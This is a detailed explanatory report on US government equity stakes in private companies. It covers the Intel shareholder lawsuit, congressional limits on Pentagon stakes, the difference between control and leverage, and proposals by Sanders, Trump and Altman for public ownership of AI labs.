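Stan summarizes documents from the lawsuit, reported by WIRED in late November, that give more detail about the pressure. According to Intel's notes of an August call from David Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer whom Trump later appointed to U.S. Steel's board, Shapiro warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary that went to the directors, he accepted that they could refuse but said that "rejection will have consequences" he couldn't predict. He also told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.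 Two days before the board approved the deal, its minutes recorded that the government's terms were not attractive to Intel "in their current form".

Intel denies that the board gave in, arguing in its motion to dismiss that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The minutes are consistent with this, because directors who call an offer unattractive in its current form may be hoping to improve it. But getting better terms doesn't prove that Intel was free to refuse, since a company under threat can also bargain over how much it gives up.

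The notes are damaging for Commerce, but they may not be enough to undo the contract. Courts generally undo a contract for coercion only if a wrongful threat left the other side with no reasonable alternative. Shapiro named no specific punishment, and Intel could in theory have gone to court over its grants. Intel also denies that it was coerced, even though Paisner alleges coercion on its behalf.

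Commerce promised to vote with the board, which gave the directors a large shareholder on their side. Paisner calls this a personal benefit that no other shareholder received, and says Intel could have issued nonvoting stock instead. He also brings a separate claim on his own behalf, because the agreement reduced the weight of his vote.

Companies often ask large new investors to vote with the board, and Intel's other shareholders might have been worse off if Commerce could vote as it liked. But nonvoting stock would have removed that danger without helping the directors, so Paisner fairly asks why the board didn't choose it. This claim also depends less on the CHIPS Act than the others do, because the directors could lose on it even if Congress had authorized the purchase.

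### Why so few people can sue

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A taxpayer who objects to how an agency spends money usually doesn't qualify, because millions of other people share the complaint. Individual members of Congress who object that an agency ignored the law usually don't qualify either. The company that issued the shares has standing, but it has received federal money and rarely wants to fight the government. A derivative suit gets around this by letting Paisner assert Intel's injury even though Intel's directors oppose the case.

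Paisner would normally have had to ask Intel's board to sue first. He didn't, arguing that the directors could not judge such a request fairly because they had approved the deal and feared the president. If Judge Andrews disagrees, he could dismiss the claims brought on Intel's behalf without deciding whether the government's stake is lawful.

Sovereign immunity also protects Commerce, because no one can sue the federal government unless Congress has allowed it. The Administrative Procedure Act allows many suits asking a federal court to set aside unlawful agency action, but not suits for damages. Claims for money under a government contract generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, and in two emergency rulings in 2025 the Supreme Court sent disputes over canceled grants there too. Commerce could argue that Paisner is really challenging a contract. Paisner could answer that his main objection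 is that the agency exceeded the limits Congress set, and that the contract is merely the result.

The move from state court could also help Commerce. Federal courts have often dismissed agencies from transferred cases on the ground that the state court never had jurisdiction over them. Paisner might then have to sue Commerce again in federal court. The claims against Intel's directors could continue, but a judge would be reluctant to cancel Commerce's shares if Commerce were no longer a party.

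Rival contractors may also be able to sue. Press suggests that a company that loses a contract to L3Harris's missile business could file a bid protest, a legal challenge to the award. It could argue that the Pentagon's stake broke conflict-of-interest rules or made an impartial decision impossible. Courts have never decided such a case, because the procurement laws don't seem to have been written for an agency that profits from one of its bidders. The rival would have standing, since it lost the work. But a successful protest normally requires the agency to reconsider the contract, so the Pentagon might keep its shares even if it lost.

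### What a ruling would mean for other deals

A ruling that the CHIPS Act doesn't permit stock purchases would threaten every stake that Commerce took under that law, including those in xLight and Vulcan Elements. If Paisner won only because the government had already promised Intel the money, stakes that companies agreed to as part of a new award would be at much less risk. Neither ruling would affect the U.S. Steel share, which rests on section 721. The defense deals also depend on different statutes, and one district judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, but other judges might find the reasoning persuasive. The losing side would almost certainly appeal.

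Undoing the Intel deal would be complicated. Paisner asks that the shares be returned to Intel but doesn't propose that Intel return the cash, arguing that Intel was entitled to it anyway. Commerce would probably demand either its $5.7 billion or the milestones and cash-flow sharing it gave up. The shares were worth far more in November 2026 than when Intel issued them, so the government would lose billions in paper gains even if it got all its money back.

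If the government won on the merits, it would have the first court decision approving one of these stakes, and Commerce could use the CHIPS Act with more confidence. The Defense Department would still lack a ruling on what "make provision" means. A dismissal based on immunity or Paisner's failure to approach the board would leave the agencies' powers undecided, though officials would almost certainly present it as a victory.

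### What Congress has proposed

Congress could settle the question of agency power by law, and its committees have taken steps toward doing so. *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (Press, Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the fiscal 2027 defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee filed in June. The bill would give the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital its own account for equity investments, starting with $250 million, which the appropriations committees would still have to approve. It would also ban the use of the Industrial Base Fund for such purchases. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) adds that the committee wants an oversight board and regular briefings.

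The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April for the DPA Modernization Act, which would bar purchases under the Defense Production Act that leave the government with 15% or more of a company. Before a purchase, an official would have to report that the company couldn't raise the equity privately on reasonable terms, and the government would have to sell the stake as soon as commercially feasible. The bill would also deny Title III support to companies in which the president, the vice president or certain close relatives own at least 20%. Allowing purchases under these conditions would strongly imply that stakes below 15% are legal.

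A third, much stricter proposal, submitted as an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would forbid using Title III money for any "ownership interest, equity stake, or convertible security in a private entity".

The table applies each proposal to the two largest defense deals, as if it had been law when the companies signed.

| Proposal | MP Materials: $400 million of convertible preferred stock | L3Harris's missile business: $1 billion of convertible preferred stock |
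|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defense bill | Eligible industry, but too large for the first year's account | Excluded, because the account covers only minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries |
| DPA Modernization Act | At the 15% limit by the company's count, but 13% if the total includes the new shares | Probably under the limit, but hard to show that a business about to list on the stock market couldn't raise money privately |
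| House amendment | Barred | Barred if Title III paid for it |

Press also mentions the Pentagon's 40% stake in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. The 15% limit would clearly have ruled out that investment if the Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act.

None of these proposals appears to have become law. Press describes the Senate's defense bill as already passed by that chamber, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still treated it in October as the committee's version. The DPA Modernization Act had no Senate counterpart as of August. Title III was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Expiry would stop new purchases under it but wouldn't cancel old ones, and it wouldn't affect CFIUS, because section 721 is permanent.

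Some opponents don't want Congress to legalize the practice even with limits. While the two armed services committees were negotiating the final defense bill in November, a coalition that included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive group Demand Progress urged them to drop the equity provisions. In its letter, published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes* (2026), the coalition warns that equity stakes would make the Pentagon's budget requests harder for Congress to judge. If the Pentagon owned part of a struggling supplier and asked for more money to buy its products, lawmakers would have to work out whether the military needed the products or the Pentagon was protecting its investment.

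## Ownership, control and informal pressure

The DPA Modernization Act would cap the government's holding in a company at 15%, but the size of its stake is a poor guide to what officials can make a company do. The government can veto a long list of decisions at U.S. Steel with a single share, but has no vetoes at Intel despite holding hundreds of millions of shares. In November 2026, President Trump lobbied for the return of Nvidia's chief executive, though the government has announced no stake in Nvidia.

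### Positive control, negative control and leverage

Someone with enough votes to choose most of a company's directors has positive control and can in effect run the company. Negative control is the power to stop particular decisions, usually through a consent right in the charter or a contract. Leverage is the power to help or harm a company by other means, such as orders, loans, tariffs, export licenses and investigations.

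An investor who owned 600,000 of Harbor Castings' 900,000 shares would have positive control. The holder of the golden share that protects Harbor's foundry would have negative control. If the Navy bought 60% of Harbor's castings, it would have leverage without owning any shares. Harbor could legally close the foundry over the Navy's objections but might lose most of its sales.

The government can use its leverage over a company to influence decisions that no charter covers. But the company can always refuse and accept the consequences, and officials may hesitate to punish a supplier they need.

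The table uses MP Materials as the example of a defense deal.

| Company | Positive control | Negative control | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | None: one director, while Nippon chooses the rest | Strong: charter vetoes over closures, investment, prices and other matters | Strong: a breach could revive the order against Nippon's ownership |
| Intel | None: at least 5.7% of the votes, which Commerce must normally cast with the board | Almost none: the warrant makes selling the foundry expensive but doesn't forbid it | Strong: defense orders, CHIPS Act conditions, tariffs and export rules |
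| MP Materials | None: about 12% of the shares, even after full conversion and use of the warrant | Moderate: contract limits on mergers, foreign investors and certain sales | Very strong: the price floor, the purchase guarantee and the loan |

### Does a passive owner have any influence?

Intel's phrase "passive ownership" fairly describes how Commerce must vote. Commerce has promised to side with the board, so its votes don't normally help officials impose a policy that the directors oppose. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' legal liability, points out that a holder of roughly 10% could still affect votes on directors, executive pay and takeover defenses.

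Commerce agreed to be passive only as a shareholder, though. According to the blog, the government may also be Intel's regulator, grant provider and defense customer. Commerce can still ask other companies to buy from Intel, as one of its lawyers hinted before the deal.

### Finding customers for Intel

Intel's foundry badly needs outside customers. It had lost $10.4 billion over four quarters by July 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal found that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met repeatedly with Apple's Tim Cook, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk to persuade them to do business with Intel, according to Kachwala's *Apple, Intel have reached preliminary chip-making deal, WSJ reports*. Musk said in April 2026 that Tesla would use Intel's next manufacturing process at a planned chip complex in Austin.

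Nvidia made the first deal, announcing on September 18, 2025, four weeks after the government's agreement with Intel, that it would buy $5 billion of Intel stock at $23.28 a share and develop chips with the company. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told reporters that the two companies had been talking for about a year and that the administration "had no involvement in this partnership at all". Reuters' *Trump administration not involved in Nvidia's Intel investment, official says* (2025) reports the same denial from the White House. But Axios' *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Intel and co-develop chips* (2025) cites a New York Times report, based on two people with knowledge of the conversations, that the administration had approached Nvidia early that year about investing in Intel.

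Both accounts could be true, since officials may have suggested an investment in early 2025 but had no part in the deal Nvidia signed in September. If Huang's dates are right, the companies began talking before Trump returned to office. The officials' reported approach came months before the government owned any Intel stock, so it isn't evidence that the stake gave them new influence.

Trump has readily taken credit for other investors' interest in Intel. On January 13, 2026, he said that Apple, Nvidia and "a lot of smart people" had followed the government into the company, according to Tom's Hardware. His remark describes the order of events more than their cause, and Apple had not announced any investment in Intel.

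The evidence of pressure on Apple is stronger. In August 2025 Cook was in Washington seeking relief from a proposed 100% tariff on imported semiconductors. MacRumors, summarizing a later Wall Street Journal report, says that Trump and Lutnick urged him during those talks to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. Apple won an exemption after pledging to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, though it had already planned many of those investments. Cook and Trump announced the latest pledge at the White House on August 6, so at least some of this pressure probably came before the government agreed to take Intel shares on August 22.

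By May 2026, Apple and Intel had reached a preliminary deal after more than a year of talks, according to the Journal. Trump announced a partnership on June 18 (Dawn, *Trump says Apple to partner with Intel on US chip design, production*, 2026), but neither company has confirmed it. In November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that Intel had signed its first outside customer for its 18A manufacturing process but didn't name the customer. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use a version of 18A (Stan, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, 2026).

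Officials' contacts with Apple are widely reported, mostly from unnamed sources, but the claim that Apple got tariff relief in return for using Intel is an inference. The exemption came months before any formal deal, and Apple had a business reason to want a second chip manufacturer. Its main chip supplier, TSMC, was short of capacity, and Cook had said that supply constraints were holding back iPhone sales.

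The stake may still have helped, since the Journal credited it with making Apple willing to engage with Intel, according to Quartz (2026). A company that designs a chip for a particular factory needs to believe that the factory will still be running years later, and a government shareholder makes that more likely. The shares also gave officials a financial reason to look for customers, because each dollar increase in Intel's share price adds about $433 million to the paper value of the full stake. Commerce therefore stood to gain if Apple chose Intel, and it was also responsible for the investigations behind chip tariffs.

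So a passive owner can have influence. But in the reported contacts with Apple and Nvidia, officials relied on tariffs and access to the president, and did not need Commerce to cast a vote.

### Influence without shares

In August 2025 the administration agreed to grant Nvidia and AMD licenses to export certain AI chips to China in exchange for what Liedtke (2025) calls a 15% commission on the sales. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in exchange for 25% of the sales, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

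A commission of this kind can be worth more than a large shareholding. If Nvidia sold $1 billion of licensed chips in China and made $400 million in profit, a 15% commission would bring the government $150 million. Without the commission, a 10% shareholder would have a claim on $40 million of that profit, and would receive that money only if Nvidia paid it out. The government takes the commission from revenue, so it would collect the same $150 million even if the sales made no profit.

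However, the commission has a weaker legal basis than most contracts. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the main export-control statute bars fees for processing license applications. Later in August 2025, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it. A shareholder, by contrast, can cite a charter or a signed agreement.

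In November 2026 Trump took a direct part in deciding who runs Nvidia, a question that also has no obvious connection to export licenses. Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12 after reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman accused of spying for China, which China denies. Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, then said the company would not rehire him. On November 23 the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, which led governance experts to question its independence, according to AsiaOne's *Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after Trump intervention in abrupt board reversal* (2026), a Reuters report.

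Nvidia and Trump have both confirmed that the government was involved. Nvidia announced that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident on that basis that Huang posed no national security risk. Trump told CNBC he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them". He also told the Wall Street Journal he had assured the board that his administration wouldn't punish Nvidia for possible export-control or securities violations if it rehired Huang. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. He added that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

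Semafor cited a single unnamed source for the detail that Trump dialed into a board meeting, according to Mollman in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*.

Trump may be overstating his role in Huang's return. Some investors and industry leaders wanted Huang back, and more than 180,000 people signed a petition to reinstate him. Nvidia's shares had fallen after he left and rose 33% when he came back, so the directors had a strong financial reason to change their minds. But if Trump described his assurance accurately, he promised them leniency from federal regulators, which only the government can grant.

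Commerce couldn't have done the same with its Intel shares because of its voting promise. Trump's investment accounts had also bought between $152,004 and $380,000 of Nvidia stock in September. That raises questions about his motives, but such a small holding gave him no power over Nvidia's board.

The government can influence a company without owning shares. Shares and vetoes make that influence more durable, because informal pressure depends on an official who is willing to apply it. The government can also use its leverage to get shares. Four days after the Intel agreement, Lutnick told CNBC that defense contractors were possible targets because the government is such a large customer, Fortune reported.

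### When a company counts as part of the government

The Constitution mostly restricts the government, not private companies. A federal agency might violate the First Amendment by firing a worker over a political speech, but a private steelmaker wouldn't. If the government controlled the steelmaker, the worker could argue that the First Amendment restricted the company too.

The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had refused to display an artist's political billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. The Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes when three conditions are met:

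- the government created it by a special law
- it exists to further governmental objectives
- the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors

Amtrak met all three, even though the law that created it said it was not a federal agency. The Court contrasted Amtrak with Conrail, a freight railroad whose board the government controlled only until the company reduced its federal debt.

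U.S. Steel, Intel and MP Materials don't meet the test. The government's right to appoint a U.S. Steel director has no end date, but it covers only one seat. The government has no right to appoint any Intel directors, and its deal with MP gives it far less than a majority of the board. Private founders, not Congress, set up all three companies. The condition about governmental objectives is more arguable, since the administration took these stakes to strengthen domestic production, but each company still operates for profit.

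A court can also hold the government responsible for a single decision if officials coerced a private company into making it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that regulators may not coerce companies into punishing someone's speech. If an official threatened to cancel Intel's defense orders unless it fired an engineer for criticizing the president, the engineer could sue the official. The engineer would have to prove the threat, and the government's shares in Intel would add little to the case.

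### When a shareholder owes duties to the others

Delaware law, which governs both Intel and U.S. Steel, normally lets shareholders vote in their own interest. A controlling shareholder faces more limits because it could use its power over the board to enrich itself. For example, if it sold its own factory to the company, the other shareholders could ask a court to examine whether the price and process were fair.

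Since a 2025 amendment to Delaware law, a shareholder counts as controlling only if it has a majority of the votes, a right to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with as much managerial power as a majority owner. Courts used to be more flexible. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of his pay package, although he held only about 22% of its shares. Under that approach, Intel's shareholders could have argued that the government's leverage made up for its small stake, but the one-third minimum now rules this out.

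The golden share doesn't make the government a controlling stockholder either, since it carries one board seat and no ordinary votes. Nippon is U.S. Steel's controlling stockholder, and under Delaware law, directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are expected to manage it for its parent's benefit. As a director, David Shapiro, the government's appointee, owes his duties to U.S. Steel and must therefore help run it in Nippon's interest.

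The Pentagon's 40% stake in the Korea Zinc smelting venture is a closer case. If the venture is a Delaware corporation and the stake carries ordinary votes, the Pentagon exceeds the one-third threshold. The other owners would still have to show that the Pentagon has enough power over management.

Even a majority stake might not subject the government to a controlling shareholder's duties. During the rescue of AIG, a trust set up for the benefit of the Treasury received almost 80% of the insurer's votes. Starr International, once AIG's largest shareholder, sued the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for breaching those duties. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2014 because the duties, which arise under state law, would have conflicted with the bank's federal role in stabilizing the economy. That reasoning fits an emergency rescue better than a purchase of shares in a healthy chipmaker,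 so the Commerce Department might find it harder to rely on if it ever took control of Intel.

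## Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

In mid-2026, President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all supported giving the public a stake in the leading AI companies. Their proposals range from a voluntary gift of 5% to a compulsory transfer of 50%. None had led to a transfer of shares by early December, and there appear to be no reports of a signed agreement, a presidential order or a new law.

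A public stake in AI companies can serve two separate purposes, though news coverage often treats the proposals as versions of one idea. A fund with nonvoting shares could pay citizens some of the gains if the companies become enormously valuable. A government that wants to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model needs votes, board seats or vetoes, but not dividends. Sanders wants both control and shared wealth, and lists them as separate aims in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Trump and Altman have mostly talked about the money.

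| Proposal | Size | Source of the shares | Holder | Votes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy paper, April 2026 | Not stated | Left for officials and AI companies to work out | A public wealth fund | Not stated | Give every citizen a stake in growth from AI |
| Trump's remarks, June 2026 | Not stated | Gifts from the companies | Undecided | Not stated | Make the public a partner in AI's success |
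| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50% of each class of stock | New shares that companies must issue as a tax | A fund in the Treasury | A seven-member commission votes all the shares | Democratic control and shared wealth |
| Altman's plan, as reported in July 2026 | 5% of each leading US lab | Gifts from the companies | A shared fund modeled on Alaska's | Not reported | Share the profits from AI |

### Sanders's bill: half the stock and half the votes

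On June 18 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would impose a tax that companies pay in newly issued stock. A company with 1 million shares would issue another 1 million to the Treasury and receive nothing for them. The rule would apply to each class of stock separately, so the Treasury would match any existing shares with extra votes, and a founder couldn't keep control by holding them.

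The tax would also apply to any shares a company issues later, including those it pays to employees, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, and raises $10 billion by selling new shares. It must also give the fund the same number of shares for free. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. The original private owners' stake has fallen from $50 billion to $45 billion. That would be a heavy burden on frontier labs, which raise money often and pay many employees partly in stock.

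The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from certain AI businesses, including models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, AI data centers, the chips inside them, and advanced robotics. The definition covers OpenAI and Nvidia, and probably Intel, where the Commerce Department is already a shareholder. Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI work from their other businesses, so Google and Meta would have to split up before the Treasury took half of the AI part.

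A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would vote the shares and elect as many directors as those votes allow. The directors it chose would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if that reduced the company's profits. The bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

The president would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes the candidates as "bipartisan names", but the same party often holds both leadership posts. The stronger safeguard is that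 no more than four commissioners may belong to one party.

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one if all the private owners opposed it. They seldom all vote the same way, so the commission could usually find the few extra votes it needed. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* fairly describes the plan as effectively putting the companies under federal control.

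On AI development, Sanders stresses above all that the public should be able to "slow it down", but one clause could restrict the commission's power to do so. The clause bars the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. If the commission used its votes to make every lab pause training at once, the companies could argue that it had broken this rule.

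### Where the $1,000 payments would come from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. Half of OpenAI is worth $426 billion, about 6% of that total, at the $852 billion valuation from its March 2026 funding round. Most of the fund's value would therefore have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and the AI businesses of the largest technology firms.

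The payments are based on the fund distributing 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion. It isn't clear where the cash would come from. Congress would have to appropriate the money each year, and the bill provides that no payment shall require the fund to sell its shares. Without sales, the fund would depend on dividends, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Asked what would happen if they stayed unprofitable, Sanders replied, "We will see what happens." He added that the public couldn't lose money because it wouldn't be paying for the stock. The public would have no purchase price to lose, but the shares would produce cash only if the companies paid dividends or the fund sold some of its stock.

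Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he doesn't expect normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". If the companies paid dividends equal to 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $205 for each US resident. To pay each resident $1,000, it would also have to sell about $272 billion of stock every year. Each sale would reduce the commission's votes, so Sanders's two aims would conflict over time.

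Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects to the comparison with the funds in Norway and Alaska. DeHaven argues that those governments saved revenue from natural resources they already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI companies built their models from books, art, code and conversations that belong to everyone. That is a reason for some public return, but not for setting the share at half or extending the tax to companies that make chips or robots. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

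### Trump and Altman: a share of the gains

Trump's version is much vaguer. On June 5 he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies (Miami Herald, *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*). He said he had already discussed the idea with the companies. His comments surprised some of the leading companies, four people told the Washington Examiner (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026).

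His advisers disagreed about who should hold the shares. Semafor reported later in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

Their disagreement also affects how much control the government would have over the companies. If the shares went into millions of children's accounts, the government would normally have no votes of its own, but officials running a sovereign wealth fund could vote its shares unless they promised not to. The federal government doesn't have such a fund. Trump called for one in February 2025, but officials later dropped the plan over concerns about the national debt, and DeHaven notes that an executive order can't create one.

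Altman had suggested government stakes to Trump in early 2025, before any of the deals with U.S. Steel, Intel or MP Materials. In April 2026 his company, OpenAI, published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which proposed a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that passes investment returns on to citizens. According to a passage quoted by NOTUS, the fund would buy "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and in firms that use AI. Officials and AI companies would decide together how to finance it. The fund wouldn't need a gift of OpenAI stock, because the government could give it cash to buy shares on the market.

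On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and wanted every other leading American lab to give the same percentage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* summarizes the report, which relied on two people familiar with the talks. The shares would go into a vehicle modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The companies would donate the shares rather than sell them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. The Financial Times called the talks conceptual, and OpenAI declined to comment to the newspaper.

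Altman argues that a financial stake is the best way to share AI's profits with the public, according to The Decoder. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who called the proposal a "political move" to win favor with the administration.

The timing made this suspicion plausible, since OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request six days before the report. But Altman had first made the suggestion more than a year earlier, so the delay can't have prompted it. He may believe in the idea and also find it useful, because OpenAI needs the government's goodwill and faces public anger over the jobs that AI might replace.

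A 5% stake would give the government little formal control, even with ordinary votes. The Commerce Department has a slightly larger share of Intel's votes and can't direct the company. A large stake wouldn't necessarily bring control either. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NOTUS that the public should refuse "tip money" and take 50% of the companies, the same share as in Sanders's plan, but he wants to distribute that equity to citizens. If citizens received the shares directly, hundreds of millions of people would each have a tiny vote, and no commission would vote on their behalf.

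### What a 5% gift would be worth

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of the roughly 342 million US residents. If the fund earned 5% a year and paid out all its earnings, each resident would receive $6.23 a year, and a family of four would receive about $25.

The table compares that gift with larger ones. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth about $1 trillion when they go public.

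| Holding | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1 trillion | $50 billion | $146 | $7 |
| 5% of OpenAI and 5% of Anthropic at $1 trillion each | $100 billion | $292 | $15 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $426 billion | $1,246 | $62 |

Alaska's fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. To pay every US resident the same amount from a 5% annual return, a national fund would need about $6.8 trillion. If the fund consisted entirely of 5% stakes in AI companies, those companies would need a combined value of $137 trillion, about 160 times OpenAI's March valuation.

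The 5% return is only an assumption, and it may not come as cash. If OpenAI paid no dividend, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year to make the payments. If the share price rose by about 5% a year, the remaining shares would be worth roughly the same in total. If the price never changed, the fund would have sold half its shares after 14 years, and the payments would also have halved.

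A gift of this size would matter more to each recipient if fewer people shared it. Dividing $42.6 billion among the country's roughly 73 million children, which is close to what Bessent proposed, would give each child about $580. Dividing it among 10 million workers who had lost their jobs to AI would give each worker $4,260. The case for equity also depends on growth. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the yearly payment to each resident would rise from $6 to $62, which would still be small next to a lost salary.

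### Who would bear the cost

OpenAI's existing owners would bear the cost of the government's stake, since the government would pay nothing for the shares and OpenAI would pay no cash. If the company issued enough new shares for the government to hold 5%, the existing owners' combined stake would drop from 100% to 95%, and the company would be worth no more than before. An investor who had owned 10% would end up with 9.5%, a paper loss of about $4.3 billion. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI and employees who own stock would lose in the same proportion. If a single shareholder donated existing shares instead, only that shareholder would bear the loss.

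If OpenAI calculated a "5%" gift from only the shares that existed before the new ones were issued, as Intel and MP Materials did for their government stakes, the government would own 4.8% of the company, worth $40.6 billion. Intel received money for its shares, but OpenAI's owners would receive only whatever goodwill the gift earned them in Washington and with the public.

By July both OpenAI and Anthropic had confidentially filed for initial public offerings. If a lab made its gift before listing, new investors would pay a price that accounted for the extra shares, and the earlier owners would bear the loss. A gift after the listing would also cost pension funds and ordinary savers who had bought the stock, so some Americans would be paying for part of their own dividend.

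If the only aim is to share wealth, the government could tax AI companies without owning stakes in them. Axios lists suggestions including a percentage of pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." in response to the equity idea.

A token tax would bring in cash immediately, even from a company that makes no profit, though customers might pay much of it through higher prices. An income tax would raise little from a lab that reinvests everything it earns. Shares in such a lab can still gain value if investors expect profits in the distant future, but the public can't spend that value until the fund receives a dividend or sells shares.

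### How the other companies responded

Altman has a commercial reason to want every leading lab to take part. If OpenAI alone gave away 5%, its owners would bear a cost that its rivals' owners avoided. Rivals might also object to the government holding a stake only in OpenAI. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud computing network io.net, told Axios that a stake in one AI company would give that company "a government stamp of approval".

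Anthropic has supported public ownership of AI stock in principle without offering any of its own. In a policy paper from June, it proposed "pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before AI disrupts their work, with priority for workers in the most exposed jobs. Sanders's essay quotes Anthropic's earlier proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I.", and his bill quotes Anthropic as wanting such a fund to "shape the sector's behavior", which suggests that Anthropic had some form of public influence in mind as well as shared wealth. But a source told Reuters in July that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake in Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

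Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the company had not spent "a ton of time" on Trump's idea, according to *Meta not focused on Trump’s idea for government ownership of AI* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the 5% plan in July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reports. Neither appears to have taken a public position since. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called for the federal government to send people checks, but that doesn't commit him to giving up stock.

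The 5% formula is also harder to apply to Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX than to OpenAI or Anthropic, because they also have large businesses outside AI. Alphabet could contribute 5% of all its stock, much of whose value comes from search and advertising, or 5% of its AI business, which it would first have to separate from the rest. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and SpaceX launches rockets and runs a satellite network. Sanders's bill would deal with this problem by forcing companies to split. There is no sign that Altman's plan includes a similar rule, and a voluntary plan couldn't impose one.

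At a meeting in early June, Altman told Sanders that he couldn't support a 50% stake but wanted to work with him to promote the general idea, according to Fortune (2026). Trump had promised to gather "the top 12 or 15 executives", but had not yet done so when Semafor described the talks later that month. One AI lobbyist doubted that any company, even those that had praised the idea, would seriously try to carry it out. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, called the idea a "head-scratcher". The Financial Times reported that Altman's plan might require an act of Congress, so he may need votes from skeptics like her.

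## Legal routes to a stake in a frontier AI lab

Most companies that gave the government shares needed something from it that private investors couldn't or wouldn't provide. A comparison with four earlier deals suggests that the leading AI labs are in a stronger position.

| Deal | What the company needed | Position of the AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | Permission for its sale to a Japanese buyer | No foreign company is known to be trying to buy one |
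| Intel | $8.9 billion in federal awards it had not yet received | They have few federal grants |
| Lithium Americas | Easier terms on a $2.26 billion federal loan | They raise money privately, though their data centers may need federal loans, land or power |
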